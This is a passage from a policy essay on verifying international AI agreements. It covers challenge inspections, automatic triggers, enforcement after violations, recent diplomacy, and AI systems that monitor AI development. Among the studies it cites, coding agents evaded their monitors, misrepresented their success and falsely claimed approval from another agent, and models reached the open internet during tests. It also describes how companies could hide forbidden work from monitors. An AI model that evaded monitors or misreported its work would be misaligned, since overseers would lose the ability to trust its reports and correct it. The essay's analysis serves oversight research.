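The searches would make it hard to remove a thousand servers but would do little to stop someone copying a model, since a file with a trillion one-byte weights takes about five minutes to cross a 25-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors would therefore look mainly for chips, cooling equipment and people who could explain what the site was for.

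The agency could carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, although the Council could change the limit by majority vote. Whether 20 is enough depends on how well the agency can choose its targets. If one of 200 suspicious buildings holds a secret data centre, inspecting 20 at random gives a 10 percent chance of finding it. If intelligence narrows the list to 40 buildings, the chance rises to 50 percent. Negotiators would probably argue over this limit, as they did in 1963 over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections.

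To improve the choice of targets, *Article X* obliges members to use their satellites and other national technical means. It also forbids them to interfere with other members' technical means or to conceal activities from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that all ten clauses against interference and all seven against concealment in the Uppsala database belong to bilateral treaties, so including such clauses in a worldwide treaty would depart from past practice. The draft would also require members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel, and would make retaliation a violation of the treaty. A government that was already hiding a data centre might retaliate anyway, but the promise of asylum could still persuade employees to come forward if they were able to travel.

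The protections for secrets give the inspected state some control. It and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, who may tell the Council only what is relevant to the treaty. The inspected state could stall by rejecting every proposed inspector. The agency is supposed to prevent this by keeping lists of inspectors whom members have approved in advance, but the article doesn't set a minimum number of inspectors for each list.

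### Inspections without an accuser

Under MIRI's rules, an inspection needs the votes of eight governments, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that a member demands goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Yet no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. The rule for approving an inspection may matter less than governments' reluctance to accuse one another.

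Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, propose a new organisation that would work with industry as the OPCW does and use technology modelled on the test-ban treaty's sensor network. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously gather data on electricity grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, plus any readings operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites when a state asked or when the data looked wrong. A sufficiently serious anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state would have to accuse another.

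| | MIRI's draft | Uppsala proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday monitoring | Inspectors or secure devices at every covered cluster | Network of data from grids, exports and cloud services |
| Who starts a challenge inspection | A state or the agency's analysts | The monitoring system, when an anomaly crosses a threshold |
| Who approves it | A majority of the Council | Nobody, once the threshold is set |
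| Annual limit | 20 per country | None proposed |

Automatic triggers would make inspections less insulting to the host country, because each visit would follow from a rule it had already accepted. But they would also produce false alarms. The target for the power detector described earlier was one false alarm per honest site every 1,000 days. At 100 honest sites, that would mean about 36 unnecessary inspections a year. Under MIRI's limit, the year's quota would run out in July, and a cheat could exhaust it sooner by causing odd readings at honest sites.

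The organisation could wait for two different signals before sending anyone. If the signals were independent and each had the same false-alarm rate, 100 sites would together produce about one false alarm every 27 years. But if each signal caught 87 percent of violations, the two together would catch only about 76 percent. Real signals would also not be fully independent, since an unusual but innocent job might disturb both power use and cloud traffic. A milder first response, such as an automatic demand for the site's records, would make frequent alarms easier to tolerate.

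Governments would then argue about where to set the threshold. Those that once avoided accusing a powerful state might instead lobby for a threshold that its data centres would never cross. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to future work. A trigger removes the need for an accuser, but a great power could still refuse entry to the inspectors.

### Finding inspectors whom both sides accept

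A state with its own frontier AI companies has a conflict of interest as a verifier, because it might go easy on them or use inspections to study a rival's methods. The Lowy Institute article argues that countries without frontier laboratories therefore make better verifiers, and suggests Australia. Australia runs 21 stations in the nuclear test-ban monitoring network, the third most of any country, and hosts 160 data centres where researchers could test equipment. It also took the test-ban treaty to the UN General Assembly in 1996, after a single state blocked the text in negotiations that required consensus.

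The article concedes that Australia, as an American ally, would not look neutral to Beijing, and suggests that it contribute to a multilateral body instead. An inspection team could balance Australians with inspectors from countries closer to China. The nuclear test ban treaty is an encouraging but incomplete precedent, because Australia rescued the text but the treaty has still not entered into force. Countries without frontier AI companies may also lack people who understand frontier training. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years and no explicit mandate for verification, and the office that handles Australia's nuclear and chemical obligations does not deal with AI.

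Any inspectorate would struggle to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, the price of 1,250 chips at $40,000 each. States that can afford AI data centres can afford this, but they would have to abandon normal civil-service pay scales. They would also have to manage inspectors who hoped to work for the companies they inspected. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits employment to seven years.

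Rival governments may need research they both trust before they can agree on inspectors to trust. On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published the joint paper on US-China verification mentioned in the first section. In it, Shih and colleagues divide verification into three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These are roughly people examining an organisation, cryptographic or mathematical evidence about its computing, and monitoring built into the equipment. An agency or a pair of rival governments could use all three, so a state could accept the technical work without first choosing an institution.

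The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Engineers can begin this work before diplomats agree on a treaty. Shih and colleagues say the existing mechanisms vary in maturity, and they call for more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The paper shows that experts from both countries can agree on a vocabulary for verification, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

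### What happens after a violation

Discovering a suspicious site only starts the process. A typical response would have five stages, although a serious case could skip some of them.

1. The verifier asks for clarification. The commentary on MIRI's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* gives the accused state five days to reply, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and accepts that even this may be too long.
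2. Inspectors visit the site if the answer is unsatisfactory. A refusal to admit them would count against the host.
3. The verifier publishes its finding, or at least tells the other members. It may have to leave out evidence that would expose an intelligence source or a company's methods.
4. The Council recommends remedies, including sanctions. Under MIRI's draft it could also refer the case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.
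5. If nothing works, the other parties withdraw or suspend their own obligations.

The fourth stage of MIRI's procedure is weak because permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions, although the draft does not let them veto inspections. The agency could therefore prove a violation by a permanent member, or by a state under its protection, and still be unable to obtain binding penalties. Member states could still impose sanctions on their own. Scher and colleagues list measures including export controls, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the forbidden project. Disrupting a project in a nuclear-armed state could start the war that the agreement was meant to make less likely, so the threat may not be credible.

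The payoff table in the first section shows why this matters. The earlier calculation assumed that the other state would always respond once it caught a cheat. Suppose instead that the verifier detects cheating with probability *p* and that the others respond with probability *r*. A cheat that nobody punishes keeps its payoff of 4, so cheating yields on average

4 − 3*pr*

which is below the 3 for honesty only if *pr* exceeds one third. With 90 percent detection and a 30 percent chance of a response, *pr* is 0.27 and cheating pays. If a secret lead is worth 20, then even certain detection deters a cheat only if the chance of a response is above 89 percent. Spending more on sensors cannot make up for a response that nobody expects.

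Two rivals inspecting each other have one credible threat, which is to resume development. In the table, a state that catches its rival cheating gets 1 by racing and 0 by continuing to hold back, so it does better by carrying out the threat. Most members of a worldwide agency have no frontier programme to resume, so they would have to rely on sanctions, which also hurt the countries that impose them.

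A state's threat to resume AI development is believable only if it keeps chips and trained staff in reserve. MIRI's draft leaves chips in use, which preserves this reserve but also lets a violator break out quickly. Destroying chips would slow a violator but weaken the other side's ability to respond. No approach avoids both problems, though slowing breakout seems more important if detection is slow.

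Withdrawal needs its own rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, enough time for 100,000 chips to complete three runs of 10²⁶ operations. An AI agreement would have to keep inspectors and sensors in place during the notice period, and require a departing state to return any chips or technology it had received as a benefit of membership. Enforcing the return would be difficult against a state that is already leaving.

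### What governments have agreed to

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

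The clearest request for verification came from Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. He proposed systems that states could use to assess frontier AI and verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents.

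Governments disagreed more. The French foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN and strengthen supervision, while Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

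This was settled policy. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the State Department's Jacob Helberg had argued against a global framework in June. The day before the Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI and would keep its lead over China, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He called international oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

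China's stated position is more favourable. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that China called for shared global governance at the Council meeting, and *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. But supporting oversight in general is easy, and neither statement commits China to admit inspectors to its data centres.

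#### The US-China channel

The US government rejected global governance but kept talking to China. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the dialogue grew out of the two presidents' summit in Beijing in May, although at first only the Chinese government announced it as a formal result. At their summit in Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The American statement called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

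Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods could help a future verifier, because both sides would need to agree on what a test measures, but it does not let either side test the other's models. The governments also had not publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

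The Shenzhen summit produced a more specific promise. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not describe any way to check this. Checking would be very hard because an inspector would need to see how a decision moved through a rival's military command system. Harack and colleagues judge that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons and other mobile devices in sensitive fields face severe political obstacles, even where data-centre computing might be verifiable.

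#### Voluntary promises and the UN proposal

Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page safety pact at the White House on 29 September. They promised strong internal controls and partnerships with outside auditors. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and that it includes no penalty for ignoring it. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. That change would give the government its own evidence, which it would need before it could vouch for American companies to anyone else.

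The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

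On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), though he cannot make any government join it. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

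| Initiative | What it promises | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Talks, shared test practices and alerts | None announced |
| Trump-Xi agreement on military AI | Human involvement in military decisions | None announced |
| White House company pact | Internal safety controls | Outside auditors, with no stated penalties |
| Paris Call | Safety testing and incident alerts | Outside tests "where appropriate" |
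| Guterres's proposal | A global framework within a year | Common methods and independent oversight, still to be designed |

None of these initiatives gives one state the right to check another. The auditors and testers would examine companies, and the companies or their own governments would largely decide how far the examination went.

The US objects to global bodies, which leaves more room for mutual inspection than for an agency, while China says it prefers the UN, which favors an agency. The incident channel is the only arrangement both have accepted, and it could become a modest start on verification. A government that receives an alert will want to know what happened, whether the system is still running and how the other side knows. If the two governments agreed on a deadline for answering such questions, they would have a version of the clarification procedure in MIRI's draft without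 creating an agency or admitting inspectors.

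## How could AI systems do the monitoring?

Any verifier with access to AI companies' records would have more evidence than its staff could read. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity to find four security tests in which a model had reached the open internet (Stan 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). At one minute per transcript, the OPCW's hundred or so inspectors would need about 40 years to read them all. A monitoring AI, which examines evidence about AI development for a verifier, could do most of this reading.

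People also stop paying attention. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, cites a trial in which Anthropic compared 1,053 paid testers of its coding tool with an automated check. The testers approved 97 percent of the actions the tool asked permission to take and caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The automated check caught 89 percent. Trained inspectors would probably do better than users who want to get on with their work, but they may not do much better after reading thousands of log entries in a month.

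The other argument for a monitoring AI is that it could keep secrets. A foreign official who had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report could not unlearn it. Harack points out that programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the job requires, and that every party can inspect every byte of it. Nobody can give the same guarantee about a human inspector. A monitoring AI could therefore read a secret training method, report only an agreed verdict, and then be erased.

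Harack's guarantee covers only ordinary code, such as the program that surrounds a monitoring AI and controls what leaves the computer. Both sides could inspect that program, but they could not read the AI's billions of weights and prove what it will conclude.

A one-word answer to a question like "Is this company improving its models too fast?" would also hide uncertainty about the evidence. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. The method is better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a particular job trained a model.

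### Who has proposed it?

Nobody seems to have published a complete plan for an international body that uses AI to oversee AI development. Governments and the UN have each proposed an oversight body, but neither proposal, as reported, uses AI systems to do the monitoring. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international organisation to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres made his November request for a global framework at an AI safety summit in Barbados and called for independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

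Cankaya, whose MIRI working paper describes the sealed room in the operator's building, proposes running "inspector agents" inside it. Rowstron, of the British government research agency ARIA, designed an AI auditor that reads private files and can return only one of four fixed answers (*Agentic Witnessing*, 2026). His running example is software that accompanies scientific papers.

| Part of the idea | Who proposes it | What that proposal leaves out |
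|---|---|---|
| International monitoring body | Finland, Norway and 20 other countries; Guterres | A role for AI systems |
| Treaty agency with inspectors | MIRI's draft treaty | A detailed role for AI systems |
| AI agents that screen declared work | Cankaya | Who investigates a bad result, and how |
| AI auditor with fixed answers | Rowstron | Any connection to treaties |
| AI sorting of workload logs | Dean and Larsen | A foreign verifier |

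In these technical proposals, the AI gathers or judges evidence but cannot order an inspection or impose a penalty. The Uppsala plan described in the previous section comes closest, since an anomaly in its monitoring network would automatically trigger an inspection. But the trigger is an agreed threshold, which both sides could read and argue about in advance.

#### The biological weapons proposal

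President Trump has proposed using AI to verify a different treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by developing an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. The convention has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for it in 2001.

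Trump did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would follow if it found a violation. The first gap is the most serious because, without a right to enter laboratories, the system would have to rely on sources such as scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, which rarely show whether a fermenter is making vaccines or weapons. Better analysis could not make up for this missing evidence.

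It is unclear whether the announcement led to a working system, and neither Cankaya's design nor Rowstron's builds on it. A year later Trump rejected global control of AI before the same assembly, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The two positions are compatible, because using AI to enforce a weapons treaty does not require a world body that controls AI. But they suggest that the US government would more readily accept the use of AI to verify agreements than the verification of AI itself.

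### Searching for hidden sites

A verifier looking for undeclared data centres could give a monitoring AI satellite images, customs and company records, and any available electricity data. The AI would divide the images into small tiles and score each one for signs of a data centre, such as rows of cooling units beside a new substation. It would remove the declared sites, then look for records that fit the remaining buildings. For example, a company with no known business might have imported large transformers to the address of one of these buildings. The AI would then rank the buildings and list the evidence for each, and human analysts would check the results before anyone asked for an inspection.

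Image searches of this kind have worked for missile sites. In 2017 Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained an image classifier to find anti-aircraft missile sites in almost 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The software reduced about 19.6 million image tiles to around 2,100 candidate locations. Four novices then reviewed the candidates in 42 minutes on average, about 80 times faster than a search by eye and with nearly the same accuracy. Data centres may be harder to find this way, because they can look like warehouses, while missile sites have a distinctive layout.

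The other records matter because an image search alone can leave too many buildings to inspect. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, one of which contains a secret data centre, and each stage of screening has a 90 percent chance of keeping that building on the list. If the image search wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings, about 1,000 remain on the list. With MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, inspectors would have about a 2 percent chance of reaching the right one. If trade and energy records then clear 95 percent of the wrongly flagged buildings, about 50 remain and the chance rises to about 32 percent.

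The search needs no access to the suspected state's secrets and no sealed computer. Each country could run its own system instead of agreeing with rivals on a shared model. Countries would still have to agree on how much evidence one must show before it can demand an inspection, because an AI system's ranking of suspected buildings would not persuade other countries by itself.

### Sorting the workload logs

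Under Dean and Larsen's plan for reporting compute, AI systems would do part of the sorting, and links between the log's entries would make this easier. Each research job points to any further jobs or agents it started. Each entry for a model's use inside the company points to the research jobs it launched, and each monitoring job points to the work it monitors.

A monitoring AI could use these links to piece together a project that somebody had split into many jobs. In the first section's example, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A company could log this as 10,000 separate jobs of 7,000 chip-hours each, and none would look unusual. But each job would have to start from weights produced by an earlier one. A system that read the whole log could follow this chain and add up the hours. An inspector who sampled 30 entries would probably see 30 unrelated experiments.

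For each entry, the system would compare the declared purpose with the code, data, chip-hours and linked jobs. It would then label the work as permitted, forbidden or unclear and give a reason. The verifier would receive the totals and a list of entries to examine more closely. The reasons might have to stay with the company, since explaining why an experiment counts as capabilities work could reveal details of the experiment.

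Anthropic has already used Claude to help estimate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This shows that an AI can use a company's records to describe what its researchers do. But Anthropic chose both the records and the model that rated the tasks, and under an international agreement the verifier would need a say in both choices.

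Instrument readings could be used to check the log. Cankaya describes an inspector built by Hausenloy and Li, in which a version of Claude reads a chip's power use, activity, memory, clock speed and temperature. It judges whether the chip was training or running a model and how large the model was, then gives its confidence and the readings that support its judgment. A log entry labeled "inference" would go to the top of the list if the readings looked like training.

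Dean and Larsen's log would contain no transcripts for customers whose data the company has promised not to keep. This is a large gap, because a company could hide its own research under such an account. The monitoring AI would have to either read this traffic as it happened or judge it by token counts and timing.

### Reading code inside the sealed computer

Logs and meters can only raise suspicion, because the operator writes the logs and the meters cannot show what a program is for. In Cankaya's design, sealed computers first match the operator's data to the hashes and run the job again, so the verifier knows that the declared job happened. Inspector agents then examine what the job was for. Cankaya's examples are whether people used a model for a forbidden purpose, whether the model's design lets humans read its reasoning, and what kind of data the developer trained it on.

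An ordinary program can do some checks, such as comparing a model's hash with a list of approved models. Cankaya reserves the AI agents for questions of judgement, such as whether a new model should join the approved list or whether its answers reveal a forbidden use. The working paper does not prescribe the agents' software or criteria. Cankaya expects the verifier to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling, and wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible. If the agents find nothing wrong, the result might contain only the hashes they checked. If they find a problem, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

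The verdict-only principle comes from nuclear arms control. CIVET, a computer system for examining warheads, analysed radiation readings but gave the inspectors only a go or no-go result, because the readings could have revealed a weapon's design. It used jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. An inspector agent has to answer much vaguer questions than CIVET did, with much more complicated equipment.

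#### How Rowstron's auditor works

Rowstron has built and tested a prototype system in which an AI audits private files. The owner keeps the files on its own machine and hashes each one beforehand, so it cannot change them during the audit. The AI auditor is meant to run in a protected area of a processor, where it can list, search and read the files. The verifier sends a question, and the auditor may request files up to 50 times before it answers. A fixed filter blocks every reply except true, false, unsure and error.

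Both the owner and the auditor sign a running hash of everything that passes between them. The auditor also writes a full explanation of its reasoning, encrypted so that only the owner can read it. The owner might open it, for instance, to defend itself in a dispute. The auditor's memory disappears when the session ends.

Rowstron tested the system on the software behind 21 published computer science papers. He asked whether the code did what the paper described and whether it had produced the reported results, along with three broader questions about its quality. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. When he gave the system the wrong paper, it correctly answered no to the first two questions every time. It also caught a real discrepancy in his own project, where an early draft described limits on the number of questions that the code did not yet enforce.

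Answers to the broader questions were less stable. Swapping the papers changed 18 of the 63 answers about whether the code was complete, well made and cryptographically sound, although the code was the same. A treaty would therefore be safer relying on questions like "Does this program update a model's weights?" than on questions like "Is this safety research?" Unfortunately, the definitions of capabilities work depend on the second kind.

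The prototype was also less private than a treaty would require. Rowstron simulated the protected processor, and the auditor sent the files it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ran on Google's computers. Rival states would want the whole model to run in protected hardware, which Rowstron expects companies will soon be able to do with frontier models.

#### How much can a verdict reveal?

Choosing one of four answers conveys at most two bits of information. Rowstron allows about 40 questions in a session, so a session can leak at most about 80 bits. That is too few to leak a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could leak one. A treaty would need to limit leakage over years as well as in a single audit.

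Counting bits also does not measure how useful the information is. A verifier could ask whether a developer trains its models by a particular secret method, and a truthful "yes" might save a rival months of experiments. The two sides therefore have to agree on which questions to allow, as well as how many. Cankaya's design could enforce this, since a simple trusted device can confirm that both parties have signed a program before the sealed computers run it.

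AI judgement is also harder to use with several computers, because a verdict leaves the sealed room only if they all agree. If the operator, the verifier and the third party each used their own monitoring AI, and each AI had an independent 95 percent chance of reaching the most reasonable verdict, all three would reach it only 86 percent of the time, and many honest jobs would end in a dispute. The computers could instead run identical copies of one model, and exact re-execution would make their answers match. But their agreement would then show only that nobody had tampered with the calculation, and a flaw in the model would affect all three.

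### Watching agents that do AI research

Monitoring AIs already watch research agents inside AI companies. They read a record of what the agent did, including its task, its written reasoning, the commands it ran and the files it changed. A live monitor reads each step before the agent carries it out and can block it. A second monitor reads completed sessions and passes the most worrying to people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect.

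AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own models (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*). IT之家 reports Anthropic's figures for such monitors. Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to the company's code, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The nonprofit Transluce has studied real sessions with coding agents (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*).

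| Use | What was examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's live monitor | More than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 | Blocked about 0.002%, or one in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's monitor for completed work | Records of agents' sessions | Flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 go to people |
| Anthropic's code reviewer | Bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai | Would have caught about a third |
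| Transluce's study | 8,600 coding sessions | About 2% had severe monitor evasion, and about 2% severely misrepresented success |

Most of these figures cover only the problems the reviewers found, not the ones they missed. The code reviewer is the exception, because Anthropic already knew which bugs had caused incidents, and the reviewer would have missed two thirds of them. The bugs it would have caught still mattered, since experienced engineers had overlooked them. Transluce's cases included agents that falsely claimed another agent had approved their work, so a monitoring AI should check such claims against the records.

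The 50 sessions that people review are one in 2,000 of those flagged. If each flagged session took ten minutes to read, a company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers to cover them all. An international verifier would face the same pressure to let the AI choose what humans see.

A company's monitor would also need different instructions under a treaty. The company uses it to catch agents that disobey, but a verifier needs to know whether the company itself is breaking the agreement, possibly with the help of obedient agents. If a company told an agent to run 500 forbidden experiments and the agent did so carefully and honestly, an ordinary safety monitor would probably not raise an alarm.

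A treaty monitor would therefore have to identify who set the research goal, what the experiments were for and whether a person made the important decisions. It might report the share of projects that AI agents led and list sessions that appeared to break the rules. This would replace the company's own estimate with one from a model that both sides had accepted.

The verifier would also need to know that the monitoring covers everything. monika_j and Hobbhahn want embedded assessors to test whether monitors cover all of a developer's internal use, whether they would detect an agent running without permission, and whether they can be trusted. Developers have shown some willingness to give outsiders this kind of access. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI told METR how they monitored AI internally and gave it access to their most capable internal models,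 including the models' raw reasoning (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). But METR is a nonprofit and was not working for a foreign government.

### One flagged job, from the log to the panel

In a hypothetical case, two states have agreed to limit the share of compute that their companies spend on capabilities work. A company logs a job as safety testing of a customer-service model. The job used 500 chips for five days, or 60,000 chip-hours.

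1. **The flag.** The AI that sorts the logs notices that a later training job used this job's output, which is unusual for a safety test. It marks the entry as unclear.
2. **The request.** The verifier sends the hashes for the job into the sealed room in the company's data centre. The company must supply the matching code, data and model.
3. **The re-run.** The sealed computers confirm that the files match the hashes, then repeat a sample of the work. The results match, so the company has supplied the real program.
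4. **The reading.** A monitoring AI answers a question that both states approved in advance: does the program do only what the log entry declares? It finds that the program gives the model thousands of coding problems, scores its answers and adjusts its weights after each batch. This is reinforcement learning that would improve the model's programming ability.
5. **The verdict.** The permitted verdicts are "matches the declaration", "does not match" and "cannot tell". The computers agree on "does not match", and both states receive those words and the hashes of the job. Nothing about the training method leaves the room.
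6. **The erasure.** The operator wipes the sealed computers. The verifier's equipment confirms this with the random-data memory test described earlier, which takes hours for storage drives.
7. **The panel.** Three officials from each state meet to decide whether to send inspectors. They have the verdict, the log entry and the power readings, but not the code.

The company tells the panel that an AI agent started the job and chose the wrong label. The verdict cannot show whether this is true, because a mistake and a lie produce the same mismatch. The panel could ask the monitoring AI to examine similar jobs from the same team. If many of those also have the wrong label, the mismatch is unlikely to be an isolated mistake. The company could also open an encrypted explanation like the one in Rowstron's design, if it thinks the details would clear it.

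The panel cannot question an AI that no longer exists, but it can have the sealed computers load a fresh copy and repeat the check on the same files, if the company is required to keep those files until the case is closed. With exact re-execution, the fresh copy should give the same verdict, so a different model would be a better test of whether the first one had misunderstood the code.

The agreement needs a rule for verdicts of "cannot tell". If they had no consequences, a company could write deliberately confusing programs to get them, but always following them with an inspection would hurt honest companies with complicated software. The states might allow each company a small number of these verdicts a year and examine its staff and records more closely if it exceeds that number.

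The panel also needs a way to break a tie, since three officials from the accused state may vote together. The agreement could let an inspection go ahead unless a majority votes to stop it, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires three quarters to stop one. The humans could then still halt an inspection based on an obvious error, but the accused state could not block one alone. Cankaya considers the meaning of "investigation" partly a political question and leaves it out of the working paper, so negotiators would have to write this part from scratch.

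### Agents that obey treaties

A separate proposal, *Treaty-Following AI*, would build compliance into the AI agents that governments use. These agents would carry out their users' instructions but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. A military planning agent, for example, might refuse an order to prepare a cyberattack on infrastructure that the treaty protects. Unlike a monitoring AI, which examines other people's work and reports to a verifier, a treaty-following agent limits its own actions and need not report anything.

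The proposal responds to two difficulties with ordinary agreements. Governments dislike the intrusive monitoring that would show how they instruct their agents, and agents may find loopholes in a treaty even if nobody tells them to look. International law would treat the agents' actions as those of the state that deployed them, so a government could not blame its software for a breach, but the agents would not become legal persons. They would interpret the treaty by either the usual international rules or special rules in the treaty itself, perhaps with a tribunal to settle disputes.

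Such agents could prevent breaches that a government did not intend, or that one of its departments ordered without authority. They could also do some of the monitoring AI's work by refusing to run forbidden AI research. But a government that wanted to cheat could give the job to an agent without that restriction. Its rival would still need the chip register, the hashes and the sealed room to confirm which models were running and whether any chips were running something else.

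## Can states trust the monitoring AI?

In the hypothetical case of the mislabelled job, two governments learned of a possible violation because a monitoring AI had read the code and reported a mismatch. Both would have to believe that the AI's reports are accurate and that it keeps to its task when nobody is checking its work. Each would also want evidence that the other side had not built it to overlook something. Test scores are good evidence of accuracy but much weaker evidence that the AI meets the other two conditions.

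### Ten violations in a million workloads

Suppose a monitoring AI reads a million workloads, ten of which break the agreement. It detects 99 percent of violations and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of honest workloads. The share of its alerts that are genuine is

violations detected ÷ (violations detected + false alarms) = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000)

or about 1 percent. The AI finds nearly all the violations, but it buries them among a thousand honest workloads. If the million workloads were one day's work and each alert took a person two hours to check, the verifier would need about 250 reviewers, who would spend almost all their time clearing innocent companies.

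Better detection would hardly help, since the AI already catches almost every violation. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise the genuine share of alerts to about 9 percent. If a second check had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent, about 91 percent of the alerts it confirmed would be genuine. It would confirm an average of 9.8 violations and only one of the thousand false alarms.

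That result depends heavily on how independent the two checks' false alarms are. In the table, some of the things that cause a false alarm in the first check, such as an unusual but legitimate program, also cause one in the second.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False alarms after both checks | Genuine share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 11 | 47% |
| 10% | 101 | 9% |
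| 50% | 501 | 2% |

Two copies of one model would make nearly all the same mistakes. Models from different companies may also make many of the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text. A second check would be more useful if it used different evidence, for example by comparing power readings with the AI's account of the code.

A large violation usually involves many workloads, which also helps the verifier. If the ten forbidden workloads all belonged to one project, the verifier would need to catch only one of them. It could set a stricter threshold that detected just half of forbidden workloads but raised a false alarm on only one honest workload in 100,000. If the detections were independent, the chance of catching at least one of the ten would still be 99.9 percent, and there would be about ten false alarms instead of a thousand. The stricter threshold would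 be a poor choice for a violation that fits into a single workload.

Someone would have to measure these error rates before the two sides could rely on them. The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure. If the AI read 3,000 compliant workloads without a false alarm, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.1 percent. To be equally confident that the AI missed fewer than 1 percent of violations, the verifier would have to see it catch about 300 in a row, and nobody has 300 real violations of an AI treaty to test it on. Researchers would have to invent them, and a state that meant to cheat would look for a kind they had not thought of.

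### Answers that please the grader

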